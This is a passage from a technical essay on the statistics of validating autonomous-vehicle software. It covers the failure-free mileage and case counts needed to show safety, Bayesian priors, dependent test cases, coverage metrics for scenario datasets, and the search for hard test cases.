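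That test was the easier one because it assumed that nobody died. To show with 95% confidence that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of passing if they were, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. More common harms take far fewer miles to test. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so the same failure-free test takes only 3.9 million miles.

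Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, did a similar calculation for New York taxis, which had seven critical crashes in about 941 million miles, or one per 134 million miles. To show that it matches this rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 401 million miles without a critical crash. Koopman and Wagner called this estimate optimistic because it assumes independent faults and representative driving.

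*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, and similar estimates from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula. It also matters little for the figure of 11 billion miles, because even the safer cars would cause about 100 deaths over that distance.

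Annex C of the carmakers' standard ISO 21448 applies the formula to automatic emergency braking, and Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. The hazard is braking for no reason, which can cause the car behind to run into the one that braked. In the example, the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions and multiply the result by −ln(α) to get the distance the system must drive without braking needlessly. If the statistics showed one such collision every 2 million km, that distance would be 6 million km at 95% confidence. If the system brakes needlessly even once, it fails, and after any changes the engineers start a new test from zero.

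ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the example uses 67%, and that 99% would make the distance 4.6 times as long. (That factor fits a starting point of 63%; from 67% it would be about 4.2.) A company can therefore avoid about three-quarters of the driving by choosing 67% confidence instead of 99%.

The example is also strict in treating every needless braking as a collision. The standard also lets engineers allow for those that do no harm. Suppose one needless braking in ten happens with another car close behind, and one in five of the drivers behind cannot stop in time. Then one in fifty leads to a collision, so the company can tolerate fifty times as many, and the distance falls from 6 million km to 120,000 km. This result depends mostly on those two fractions, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the method does not account for their uncertainty.

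### From miles to critical situations

These results are distances, and a dataset contains situations. To convert one into the other, engineers split the failure rate into two factors:

failure rate per mile = frequency of the triggering situation per mile × chance of failure in that situation

The triggering situation is whatever must be present before the failure can happen. For example, a car can fail to detect a pedestrian only if there is a pedestrian on the road. Annex C also adopted this step.

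Suppose society tolerates one harm per 100 million miles, and critical situations of all types arise once every 1,000 miles. A car then encounters 100,000 of them in 100 million miles. If every failure causes harm, the model can be allowed at most one failure per 100,000 critical situations. To show that it meets this limit, it must pass about 300,000 independent critical situations without a failure, by the rule of three.

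The final check of SMIRK, the simulated braking system from the first section, included 1,848 runs with a pedestrian. Even if the runs had all been independent and SMIRK had passed every one, the result would have supported only the claim that its failure rate was below about one in 600.

Converting miles into critical situations does not reduce the amount of evidence required. Cars in ordinary traffic would still have to drive 300 million miles to encounter 300,000 critical situations, the same distance the calculation started with. The conversion helps testers only if they can collect situations faster than ordinary traffic supplies them, for example from recordings, on a test track or in a simulator, and if those situations are as hard as the real ones.

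The total depends on each assumption. If only one failure in five leads to harm, 60,000 cases are enough. If critical situations arise every 500 miles instead of every 1,000, 600,000 are needed. The frequency is also an estimate, and Annex C has engineers split the permitted error between the two factors. A tester who wants 95% confidence overall might use 97.5% for each, which raises the count from 300,000 to about 370,000.

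Labelling errors in the dataset also reduce the number of misses a test can allow. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) worked through a test of a model that recognises stop signs. They assumed 100,000 pictures of stop signs, a tolerated miss rate of 0.2% and a confidence of 99.99%. The model passes if it misses fewer than 149. If one label in a thousand is wrong, however, some misses may go unnoticed. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss, so the model must miss fewer than 64 to pass.

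On that assumption, no dataset can show a failure rate lower than its labelling error rate. In the example with 300,000 cases, the tolerated failure rate is one in 100,000, so a labelling error rate of one in a thousand is a hundred times too high. Collecting more cases with equally unreliable labels would not help. Somebody would have to check the labels far more carefully, or show that the errors rarely hide failures.

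### One pool or fifty types

The 300,000 cases cover all critical situations together. Suppose an engineer divides these situations into 50 types, such as "pedestrian crosses at night" and "car cuts in", and a regulator wants each type to meet the limit of one failure in 100,000 separately. Each type then needs its own 300,000 cases, for a total of 15 million.

Even that number is optimistic. A model that fails once in a million cases is ten times better than the limit, but it would fail about 15 times in 15 million cases. Its chance of having no failures is roughly one in 3 million. A realistic test would have to allow a few failures of each type, which requires even more cases.

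Pooling is legitimate when the claim concerns the overall failure rate and the tester draws the cases in the proportions of the operational profile. The types do not have to be equally difficult, because the chance that the model fails in a randomly picked real encounter is the overall rate, whatever the mixture of easy and hard types. Zhao and colleagues use this probability as their basic measure of safety.

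If testers choose the proportions themselves, they must know the operational profile, because they have to weight the results by it, as in importance sampling.

A model can also pass a pooled test while failing often in a rare type of situation. If one critical situation in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user at night, and the model fails in a tenth of those but never elsewhere, its overall failure rate is exactly the tolerated one in 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is fair and who should bear the risk, and rejecting it means testing 50 times as many cases as accepting it. The European rules on driverless vehicles require safety both overall and in each relevant scenario, which implies the larger number.

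### What earlier evidence can save

The calculation so far ignores what was already known about the model before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge. An assessor begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. The updated distribution gives the probability that the model meets its limit, which an ordinary confidence level does not.

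However, an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial one. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that this model fails at most once in a million cases", and then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement.

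A formula for that answer follows from Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Suppose the assessor is sure to degree *a* that the failure rate is at most *q*, a stricter target than the limit *p*. After *n* cases without a failure, the probability that the model meets the limit is at least

*a*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

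The worst cases are a model that fails at exactly the target rate *q* and one that fails at a rate just above the limit *p*, because a run of successes is least able to tell these two apart.

With a limit of one in 100,000 and a target of one in a million, the number of failure-free cases needed to reach 95% depends heavily on *a*:

| Prior confidence that the model meets the stricter target | Failure-free cases needed |
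|---|---|
| 50% | about 327,000 |
| 70% | about 233,000 |
| 80% | about 173,000 |
| 90% | about 83,000 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs little more than a quarter of the 300,000 cases, but one who starts out 50% confident needs more than the rule of three gives. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) expects the method to have substantial advantages if the car's design justifies strong confidence in its safety before road testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

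The saving depends on being 90% sure, in advance, that the model is ten times better than it has to be. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing that confidence on independent tests, the quality of the development work and experience with comparable systems. They also point to formal methods that nuclear engineers have used to turn expert judgement into probabilities. But two careful experts could easily settle on 70% and 90%, and the one who chose 70% would then ask for nearly three times as many cases.

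Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical. They found no standard method for converting earlier experience into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing and again gives 3/*p*. Jeffreys' prior, another popular choice that statisticians also usually regard as neutral, gives about 1.9/*p*, so a company could cut its testing by more than a third just by switching priors. The sceptics seem right, at least where the developer supplies the prior, because whether a model is ten times better than required is the kind of thing testing is supposed to check.

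### Logs that omit the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad mainly study a hidden way that a cautious calculation can go wrong. They consider a monitor that watches the main driving software and either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

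In their example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a looser limit. As long as there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of decisions with the less detailed log as with the more detailed one.

Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor whose log does not record what kind of mistake it was would conclude that roughly 10 billion further successes restore the lost confidence, while an assessor who knows the kind needs about 10 trillion. Under a weaker starting assumption, no number of successes is enough.

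The infinite result arises because the weaker assumption excludes only perfect monitors. A good monitor could still make just one kind of mistake, such as needless interventions, and never miss a danger. If the monitor being assessed then misses one, the assessor has to consider that it may not be a good monitor at all, and later successes cannot remove that doubt. The stronger assumption sets a tiny minimum rate for each kind of mistake, which rules out a good monitor that never misses a danger.

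The reliability targets in the example are illustrative, and the infinity comes as much from the method's extreme pessimism as from the monitor. The practical advice is still sound. Taking the worst prior doesn't make a claim cautious if the analysis leaves out relevant facts about the failures. Salako and Muhammad show that when the data don't include the kind of failure, the assessor can still make a cautious claim by calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

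The kind of failure is hard to record because, once a car has braked, nobody can see what would have happened if it hadn't. Someone has to reconstruct that outcome from the recorded data, usually in a simulation.

### Ten ways to cut the driving

Because the distances are so large, engineers have looked for ways to reach the same conclusion with less driving. In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed ten of these methods. Their verdict was discouraging, and it is easier to believe because Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests, paid for the work.

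They judged each approach by four criteria: whether engineers can calculate the saving, whether the approach threatens the validity of the result, whether any step needed to apply it is missing, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's inner workings. They describe their ratings as subjective.

| Approach | How it would save driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count only harmful failures | Raises the tolerated number of failures | Factors may depend on one another |
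| Split the failure into trigger and response | Estimates each part separately | The chance of failure may change with each new system |
| Use redundancy | Tests independent sensors one by one | The sensors may fail together |
| Lower the confidence | Reduces the multiplier | Weakens the claim |
| Test sequentially | Lets testers check results as they arrive | The guarantee is easy to lose through a poor set-up |
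| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier evidence | No standard way to choose the prior |
| Drive high-yield routes | Concentrates on places where failures are likely | No proven way to convert results back to normal driving |
| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near misses to collisions | Results depend on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Replay old recordings | Avoids new drives | No validated way to adapt recordings to new sensors |
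| Test chosen scenarios | Replaces miles with situations | No accepted threshold for coverage |

In theory, redundancy reduces the required number of cases the most. If a camera and a radar fail independently, and the car is safe as long as one of them works, each may fail about once in 316 cases and the pair will fail together only once in 100,000. About 950 failure-free cases per sensor would then be enough, instead of 300,000. But fog, or a person half hidden by a parked van, may make both fail at once. To show that the sensors fail independently, engineers need evidence about joint failures, which are so rare that collecting it could again take a very large number of cases.

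In a sequential test of the kind Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, engineers can look at the results after every failure and decide whether to stop or continue, without starting again. But sequential testing rarely shortens the test when no failures occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it is shorter than the ordinary failure-free test only if the engineers are willing to reject about 92% or more of the systems that are good enough.

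Extreme value analysis looks more promising. Engineers measure how close the car came to a collision in each encounter and extrapolate from the nearest misses to actual crashes. In studies of ordinary driving, the method required far less driving than the failure-free test. Its estimates agreed with accident statistics, but they changed considerably depending on how closeness was measured.

For scenario tests, *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converted the required distance into an equivalent number of scenarios and compared it with the number that engineers could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one. Faster computers might close that gap, but the estimate depends on having representative scenarios and realistic sensor models, and the paper describes both as unsolved problems.

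Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten approaches have missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. Three of them (sequential testing, redundancy and counting only harmful failures) have no major missing steps, but even these lack guidance and worked examples. The researchers don't rule out combining several approaches, which might save more than any single one, but would also combine their weaknesses.

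### Dependent cases

Critics object that real cases are not independent. A car encounters many pedestrians on the same street in the same rain, so a weakness that causes one failure may cause fifty in the same evening.

The usual reply is to count whole encounters or drives, like SMIRK's runs, instead of single images. When the cases within a unit are only partly alike, survey statisticians divide the total number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per unit and ρ is the correlation between them. With about 110 images per run and a correlation of 0.5, SMIRK's 208,884 images are equivalent to about 3,700 independent ones, roughly twice the number of runs. The formula works well if engineers can estimate ρ, but that is difficult for failures they have rarely seen.

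Salako and Muhammad tested what happens when the assessor merely doubts that the cases are independent. As successes accumulate, the worst-case confidence rises at first but later falls, eventually towards zero, because a very long run without failure could come from a lasting stretch of easy conditions instead of a good model. The less the assessor doubts independence, the longer the simple formula remains a good guide. The reply therefore holds for moderate claims but gets weaker as the claimed failure rate gets smaller, which is where the method seemed most useful.

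### Changing software

Developers update their software often, and each update produces a new model, so strictly the mileage count restarts from zero. A team that releases a new version every month will never collect 300 million miles on any one version.

One reply is to follow the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to data on human drivers taking over during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. But an update can make the software worse, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires some road testing of every version. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues added that nobody can trust such trend models in advance, and that they are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

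Another reply is to carry over part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a record from one setting is worth in another. In its example, the new setting is somewhat easier, as 9% of its scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting then count as much as about 120 in the new one. Similar methods exist for software updates, but they need reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour.

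Teams can also keep the cases and run the new model on them. Carmakers already replay recorded drives, and if the sensors stay the same, they don't need a new drive for every update. But Kläs and colleagues also require that the model not have seen the test data during development. Once engineers have used a model's failures on a set of cases to repair it, a perfect score on those cases is much weaker evidence. A developer therefore needs 300,000 fresh critical situations for each major release, minus the number that the old evidence can still replace.

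### Who chooses the rate

The formula turns a tolerated failure rate into a count, but someone must first choose the rate. Kalra (2017) told the United States Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that there was no consensus on how safe driverless cars should be. Some people accept mistakes from humans but not from machines. Others might accept cars that start out slightly worse than the average driver if early use makes them improve faster. Kalra thought it sensible to allow the cars once they are safer than the average human driver, because waiting until they are nearly perfect would lead to more deaths.

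Comparing the cars with human drivers doesn't give a fixed tolerated failure rate either, because the death rate for human drivers changes over time. In 1994, Americans had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate as the benchmark, RAND's failure-free test would have required about 173 million miles instead of 275 million.

Zhao and colleagues accept that the decision to stop testing should depend on the risk assessors are willing to take. Statisticians can calculate how much testing each level of risk requires. For example, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet the European Union's indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 34 years of non-stop driving for a hundred vehicles. A limit ten times stricter would take ten times as long. Kalra told Congress that choosing such thresholds takes both objective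 evidence and subjective values, and proposed a lower threshold for early trials in controlled surroundings than for general sale.

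## The view that variety matters more than number

The rule of three treats 300,000 independent critical situations drawn at random from real use the same way whether they are mostly cut-ins on dry motorways or mostly pedestrians at night. Many test engineers think variety matters more than number. Ten thousand copies of one near miss can teach a model to handle that near miss and prove that it does, but they believe a few examples each of a hundred kinds would teach and prove more.

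Statisticians agree that copies add nothing. In their formula for dependent cases, ten thousand cases with a correlation of 1 count as a single case. They disagree with engineers who put variety first about how to collect rare types. Random sampling supplies each type in proportion to its frequency, so a type that makes up one in 100,000 critical situations appears about three times in 300,000 cases and has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. These engineers would rather list the types in advance, look for thirty examples of each, and measure their progress by coverage.

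### Counting combinations

To calculate coverage, engineers list the conditions that might affect the model, such as lighting, weather and clothing, and divide each into a few values. Lighting might be daylight, dusk, a lit street at night or an unlit one. They label every recording with its values and strike out combinations that cannot occur. Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations that appear in at least one recording.

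The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four values each can combine in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and an eleventh such condition would quadruple that. Few teams could collect a million recordings that each cover a different combination.

*Pairwise coverage* requires much less. Every pair of values, such as "unlit street" with "rain", has to appear somewhere in the dataset, whatever the other conditions are. Ten conditions can be paired in 45 ways, and each pair of conditions has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 in all. Each recording has a value for all ten conditions, so it contains 45 of the 720 pairs. A team therefore needs at least 16 recordings, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

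Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*. The weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the road surface is stone, mud or tarmac, and the road is straight or curvy. Coverage is the number of pairs of these conditions that appear together in at least one image. There are 9 possible pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and shape, and 6 of surface and shape, for a total of 21. An image of a straight stone road in sunshine covers three pairs. Adding an image of a curvy tarmac road in rain brings coverage to 6, and adding one of a curvy mud road in cloudy weather brings it to 9. Ten thousand more images of the straight stone road in sunshine would not increase coverage.

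An earlier paper, *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018), defined a general version called *k-projection coverage*, where *k* is the number of conditions that must appear together. With *k* = 1 each value has to appear, with *k* = 2 each pair of values, and so on up to full combinations. Experts can also give each value a weight. The minimum number of recordings for a pair is normally the product of its two weights, so if "unlit street" and "pedestrian crossing" both have a weight of 3, the dataset needs at least nine recordings with both. The weights express how important the experts think each value is, and the method doesn't link them to a failure rate.

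The score depends heavily on *k*. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a dataset of six recordings is scored on three conditions. Each condition has three possible values, and every value has a weight of 2. The dataset contains 83% of the required single values (*k* = 1) but only 17% of the required pairs (*k* = 2). By the same rule, it contains less than 3% of the required full combinations (*k* = 3).

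Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three or more conditions. A dataset could include pedestrians in dark clothing at night, pedestrians in dark clothing in the rain, and rainy nights, but nobody in dark clothing on a rainy night. The first section's rare combination of high speed, poor visibility and a sharp turn could be missing too. If the team required every combination of three values, the ten conditions would have 7,680 cells instead of 720. Whether the extra cells are worth filling depends on how many conditions usually have to coincide before the model fails, which the team can't know in advance.

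Somebody also has to label the recordings. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, compared real driving with a list of 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. People labelled a small number of ten-second clips. The researchers used these to train a large model that can interpret images, had it label many more clips, and then trained a smaller model that needs less computation to reproduce its labels. This makes it practical to measure coverage across a whole fleet, but if the models mistake one type of conflict for another, the dataset may appear to contain a type it lacks. The list has a sound basis in how people get into danger on the road, but driverless cars may get into danger in other ways.

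### One dataset, many scores

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, measured how much the score depends on the list. They ran 100 simulations of city traffic, each five minutes long, and analysed every run once from the viewpoint of each vehicle. About eight hours of simulated traffic thus became 1,104 hours of driving data, which they cut into 113,767 segments, such as one trip through a junction. (Segments from the same run are hardly independent, but that matters less for coverage than for a failure rate.)

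They arranged the features of a segment in a tree, because some features can occur only with others. For example, a car can change lanes only on a road with more than one lane. Each permitted combination of features is a class, and coverage is the share of classes that appear in the data.

| Features counted | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
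| Pedestrians crossing, in all surroundings | over 90% |
| Behaviour of other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs together with other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Every row describes the same driving. A company with this dataset could truthfully report 100% or 26%.

More driving of the same kind would have raised the lower scores only slowly. In the 48% row, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments. The reasons for the gaps were more informative than the percentages. Cars overtook in only 0.25% of segments on multi-lane roads, so most combinations that included overtaking never occurred. Heavy traffic never coincided with a yield sign because the three maps had only one such sign at a junction, on a small side road. An engineer can fix that by adding a map. But with all features counted, 3,702 classes were missing, which was too many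 to examine one by one, and some were probably impossible. Schallau and colleagues had no practical way to identify the possible combinations, so they divided by an upper limit on their number.

Removing impossible combinations doesn't always improve coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) examines VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Removing states that were impossible or not critical, such as aircraft flying away from each other, reduced the number of combinations by 60%, to 76,416. The test data contained 2,001 of these. Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62% because the data had contained many of the removed combinations. Nobody had designed the test scenarios for coverage, and the software lists the missing combinations so that engineers can generate them.

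In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They used ten scenario categories, such as "cut-in", and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane", which gives 180 combinations of category and tag. With a minimum of ten scenarios per combination, coverage was 100%. With a minimum of 100, their published counts give about 97%, since nine combinations fall short. The dataset contained 102,308 scenarios in which a car followed another at a steady speed, but only 819 merges into an occupied lane. Adding another 100,000 steady-following scenarios would not have changed the coverage.

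De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one of the ten categories. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was nearby, or none did anything on the list. Adding a category called "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100% without any new data. They point out that replacing the ten categories with two, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also do this. Because the tags cover only cars and trucks, the figure could reach 100% even if the dataset contained no pedestrians.

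### When one type has enough recordings

Coverage shows whether a type of situation is present, but not whether the recordings of that type include its full range, such as from gentle braking to an emergency stop. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this, called completeness, in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*. They took about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people and described each by its average deceleration, the loss of speed and the final speed. From these values they estimated how common each kind of braking is and how large the error in that estimate was likely to be. The expected error shrinks as recordings accumulate, and the team stops recording when it falls below a chosen threshold.

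With a threshold of 0.003, about 800 manoeuvres were enough if the team assumed that the deceleration was independent of the two speed values. Without that assumption, it would have needed about 28,000, ten times as many as it had. The assumption was defensible because the correlation was fairly low, but it reduced the required number 35-fold.

The threshold matters just as much. From experience with this dataset, de Gelder and colleagues suggest 0.01 for studying ordinary driving and about 0.001 for studying unusual cases accurately. Extrapolating their fitted curves to 0.001 gives roughly 54,000 manoeuvres with the assumption and 13 million without it, though it is doubtful that the curves hold that far beyond the data. De Gelder and colleagues also left out all braking to a standstill, because the method works poorly with many identical values. A team interested in emergency stops for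 pedestrians would have to analyse those separately.

### Who sets the minimum for each cell

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to turn coverage into a requirement that a team can plan for. They differ most in how they justify the number of cases per cell.

Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divide the operating conditions into pieces small enough to test thoroughly, which they call micro-ODDs. Their example is a simulated shunting locomotive that drives from one track to another in a Munich rail yard, in clear weather around midday. They used cubes as obstacles instead of listing specific ones such as rabbits, people and fallen branches. They ran each of eight situations once without a cube and once with each of six cube sizes, from half a metre to three metres, for a total of 56 runs.

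Those few runs exposed several faults. The software detected small cubes but became unreliable at about two metres and missed the largest, which were about the size of a freight wagon. It also stopped for objects on the neighbouring track, because its map described 1.5 km of curving track with only 27 points. Thousands of runs with a one-metre cube on straight track would have revealed neither fault. This is good evidence that varying the tests finds faults in few runs. However, the number of runs has no statistical basis. Schäfer and Cichon took the smallest size from earlier work on what a train must detect, chose steps of half a metre, and tested each size once per situation.

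Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, do derive a number. They define a minimum scenario set as the smallest set that meets four requirements. It must contain enough tests in every cell and tests at the boundaries between cells, such as the exact speed at which one speed range ends. It must also include every pair or triple of the values that matter most, and enough tests of each way the system could malfunction. The number of tests per cell is

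*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

where *ε* is the permitted error in the measured success rate and *δ* is the permitted chance of a larger error. The team chooses both. To know the success rate in one cell to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs 185 independent tests. To be equally confident about 100 cells at once, it needs 415 in each, or 41,500 in total. An error of 10 points is far too large for a braking system, and for an error of 1 point the numbers are a hundred times higher.

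Other researchers give dangerous cells more weight. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) weights five parameters by their importance for collision risk and reports a separate score for critical combinations, such as high speed with little time before impact. A weighted average can still be high when the dataset has a serious gap. If "pedestrian on an unlit road in rain" carries 5% of the total weight, a dataset with no such pedestrians can score 95%.

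*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a risk-weighted score with a separate gate. The dataset fails if any safety-critical cell has fewer cases than its minimum, however high the total score. The team sets that minimum and has to justify it with a confidence interval or a limit for rare events, such as the rule of three. Yang and colleagues warn that repeated trials may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If a team runs 300 robot trials in 15 sessions of 20, and trials in the same session have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 103 independent trials. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

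This proposal is probably the most defensible, because it uses the list to decide where evidence is necessary and statistics to decide how much. It is also expensive, for the same reason as testing fifty types separately, described in the previous section. A team under pressure could save money by classifying fewer cells as safety-critical.

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) bases the size of the test set on the team's budget. Engineers translate safety concerns into groups of recordings, such as night scenes or small pedestrians. They rank the recordings by how severe a missed hazard would be, how likely the condition is to occur in use, how difficult it is for the model, and how easily good average results could lead people to trust the model too much. The test set consists of the highest-ranked recordings that fit the budget, and the final report must state which groups it did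 not cover.

### Full coverage and the failure rate

A dataset with full coverage doesn't show how often a model fails. Suppose a model passes thirty well-chosen tests that together contain all 720 pairs of values. If its true failure rate on such tests is 5%, it still had about a one-in-five chance of passing all thirty.

In their case study, Arab and colleagues simulated 1,880 emergencies in which a truck blocks a T-junction, and reported 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and the range of parameters. The car avoided a collision in 81% of the simulations. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, but coverage could have been 100% at any collision rate. Also, 81% is not the rate to expect in traffic, because the simulations covered speeds and road surfaces systematically, regardless of how often each occurs. To estimate that rate, the team would have to weight the results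 by the operational profile, which requires the statistics that the coverage approach seemed to avoid.

Aviation researchers have encountered the same limit. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) requires at least one data point in every range of each parameter, but acknowledges that this doesn't make the frequencies in those ranges reliable. It also compares the data with the distribution expected in operation. Some parameters failed, partly because the researchers had assumed a broad bell curve for altitude differences, which are usually small in real encounters. They recommend using surveillance data instead.

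Another weakness of coverage is that it treats all cases in a cell as alike, though the model may handle some of them worse than others. One adult in a pale coat fills the cell "pedestrian at night in rain", so a detector that misses children can still pass. If "obstacle on the track" had been a single cell, one small cube would have filled it, and the locomotive's trouble with large obstacles would have gone unnoticed. Engineers can divide the cells further once they know which differences matter, but they often learn that from a failure.

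### Sifakis's argument and the replies to it

Joseph Sifakis demands more complete coverage than anyone discussed above. He sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe until somebody can show that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. Until then, good results apply only to the situations tested.

Sifakis told Xiao that a self-driving car performs about 15 different manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. There are 225 possible sequences of two manoeuvres and 3,375 of three, without counting variations in weather or other traffic. Sifakis would accept simulated mileage as evidence only if a company connected it to real driving and disclosed the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

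Cheng and colleagues help explain why the coverage criteria for conventional software don't carry over to self-driving cars. MC/DC, a criterion common in aviation, requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. A neural network has no such written conditions. If engineers apply MC/DC to the network's artificial neurons instead, it becomes either trivially easy or practically impossible to satisfy, depending on the type of neuron.

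Sifakis probably overstates how much the criteria achieve in conventional software. De Gelder and colleagues cite a verification textbook for the point that there is no single best way to define coverage, even for conventional software. Engineers may count how many of a program's lines, branches or paths their tests have run. A program can pass such tests and still fail in a dangerous situation that its programmers never considered.

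Defenders of partial coverage mostly respond by making weaker claims. Hüger's method produces a result together with a list of what the test missed, such as wheelchair users on unlit roads. An operator can then keep the cars off such roads until someone has collected the data. Yildiz and colleagues argue that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical, so developers need tools that show which known types are missing. De Gelder and colleagues add that 100% coverage may be unnecessary, since some cells are nearly impossible to fill, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road. But they leave it to future research to determine what lower figure would be enough, and without one a team has no rule for when to stop.

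Another answer is to make the task so small that a complete list of situations becomes plausible. Schäfer and Cichon do this with their rail yard, and they suggest that generic obstacles could avoid the problem of completeness. That may work for their locomotive, whose laser scanner checks whether anything is in the way but doesn't try to recognise it. For a camera model trained to recognise people, a generic obstacle such as a cube would be a poor substitute for a child. Sifakis also favours small tasks. Caocao, the ride-hailing company he advises, plans to concentrate on how its robotaxis stop to pick up and drop off passengers, and to check this one part at a time, which he called the right place to start.

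The statisticians' reply from the previous section, that a random sample of real traffic needs no list of types, is also still valid, but only for a team that can collect enough cases. Sifakis's objection, however, is valid against a company that relies on its coverage score alone. The score is the share of the company's own list that has been covered, so it can reach 100% however many dangerous situations the list leaves out.

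## The view that hard cases should be sought out or simulated

Random samples and coverage lists reveal few failures because the model handles most of the cases they contain. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a tester who picks pedestrians at random has to label about 10,000 of them to find one failure. Many engineers would rather pick the cases most likely to make the model fail, and simulate them if nobody has recorded any.

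*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find such cases. It distinguishes the condition that triggers an error, such as sudden glare, from the situation that makes the error dangerous, such as driving close behind another car on a motorway. A crash usually takes both, so searching only for images that cause camera errors will turn up many harmless ones.

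The argument for seeking out hard cases gets stronger as models improve. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters, so the little information about its remaining failures is hard to find among data from ordinary driving.

### Test data that exposes defects

Sahu and Carlan propose four steps for building a test dataset of problematic inputs. First, the engineer chooses a measure of data quality and works out which kind of defect it can expose. Pairwise coverage, for example, exposes missing combinations of conditions. Second, the engineer measures the dataset and adds cases if it falls short of the target. Third, the engineer runs the model on the new cases and keeps those on which it does worse than before. Fourth, the engineer can choose another measure and start again.

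Sahu and Carlan simulated hard cases for a model that recognises stop signs. On the original images, from a German collection of traffic signs, the model missed 3.3% of the stop signs. The collection had no images labelled as snowy, so they added artificial snow, and the model then missed 32.6%.

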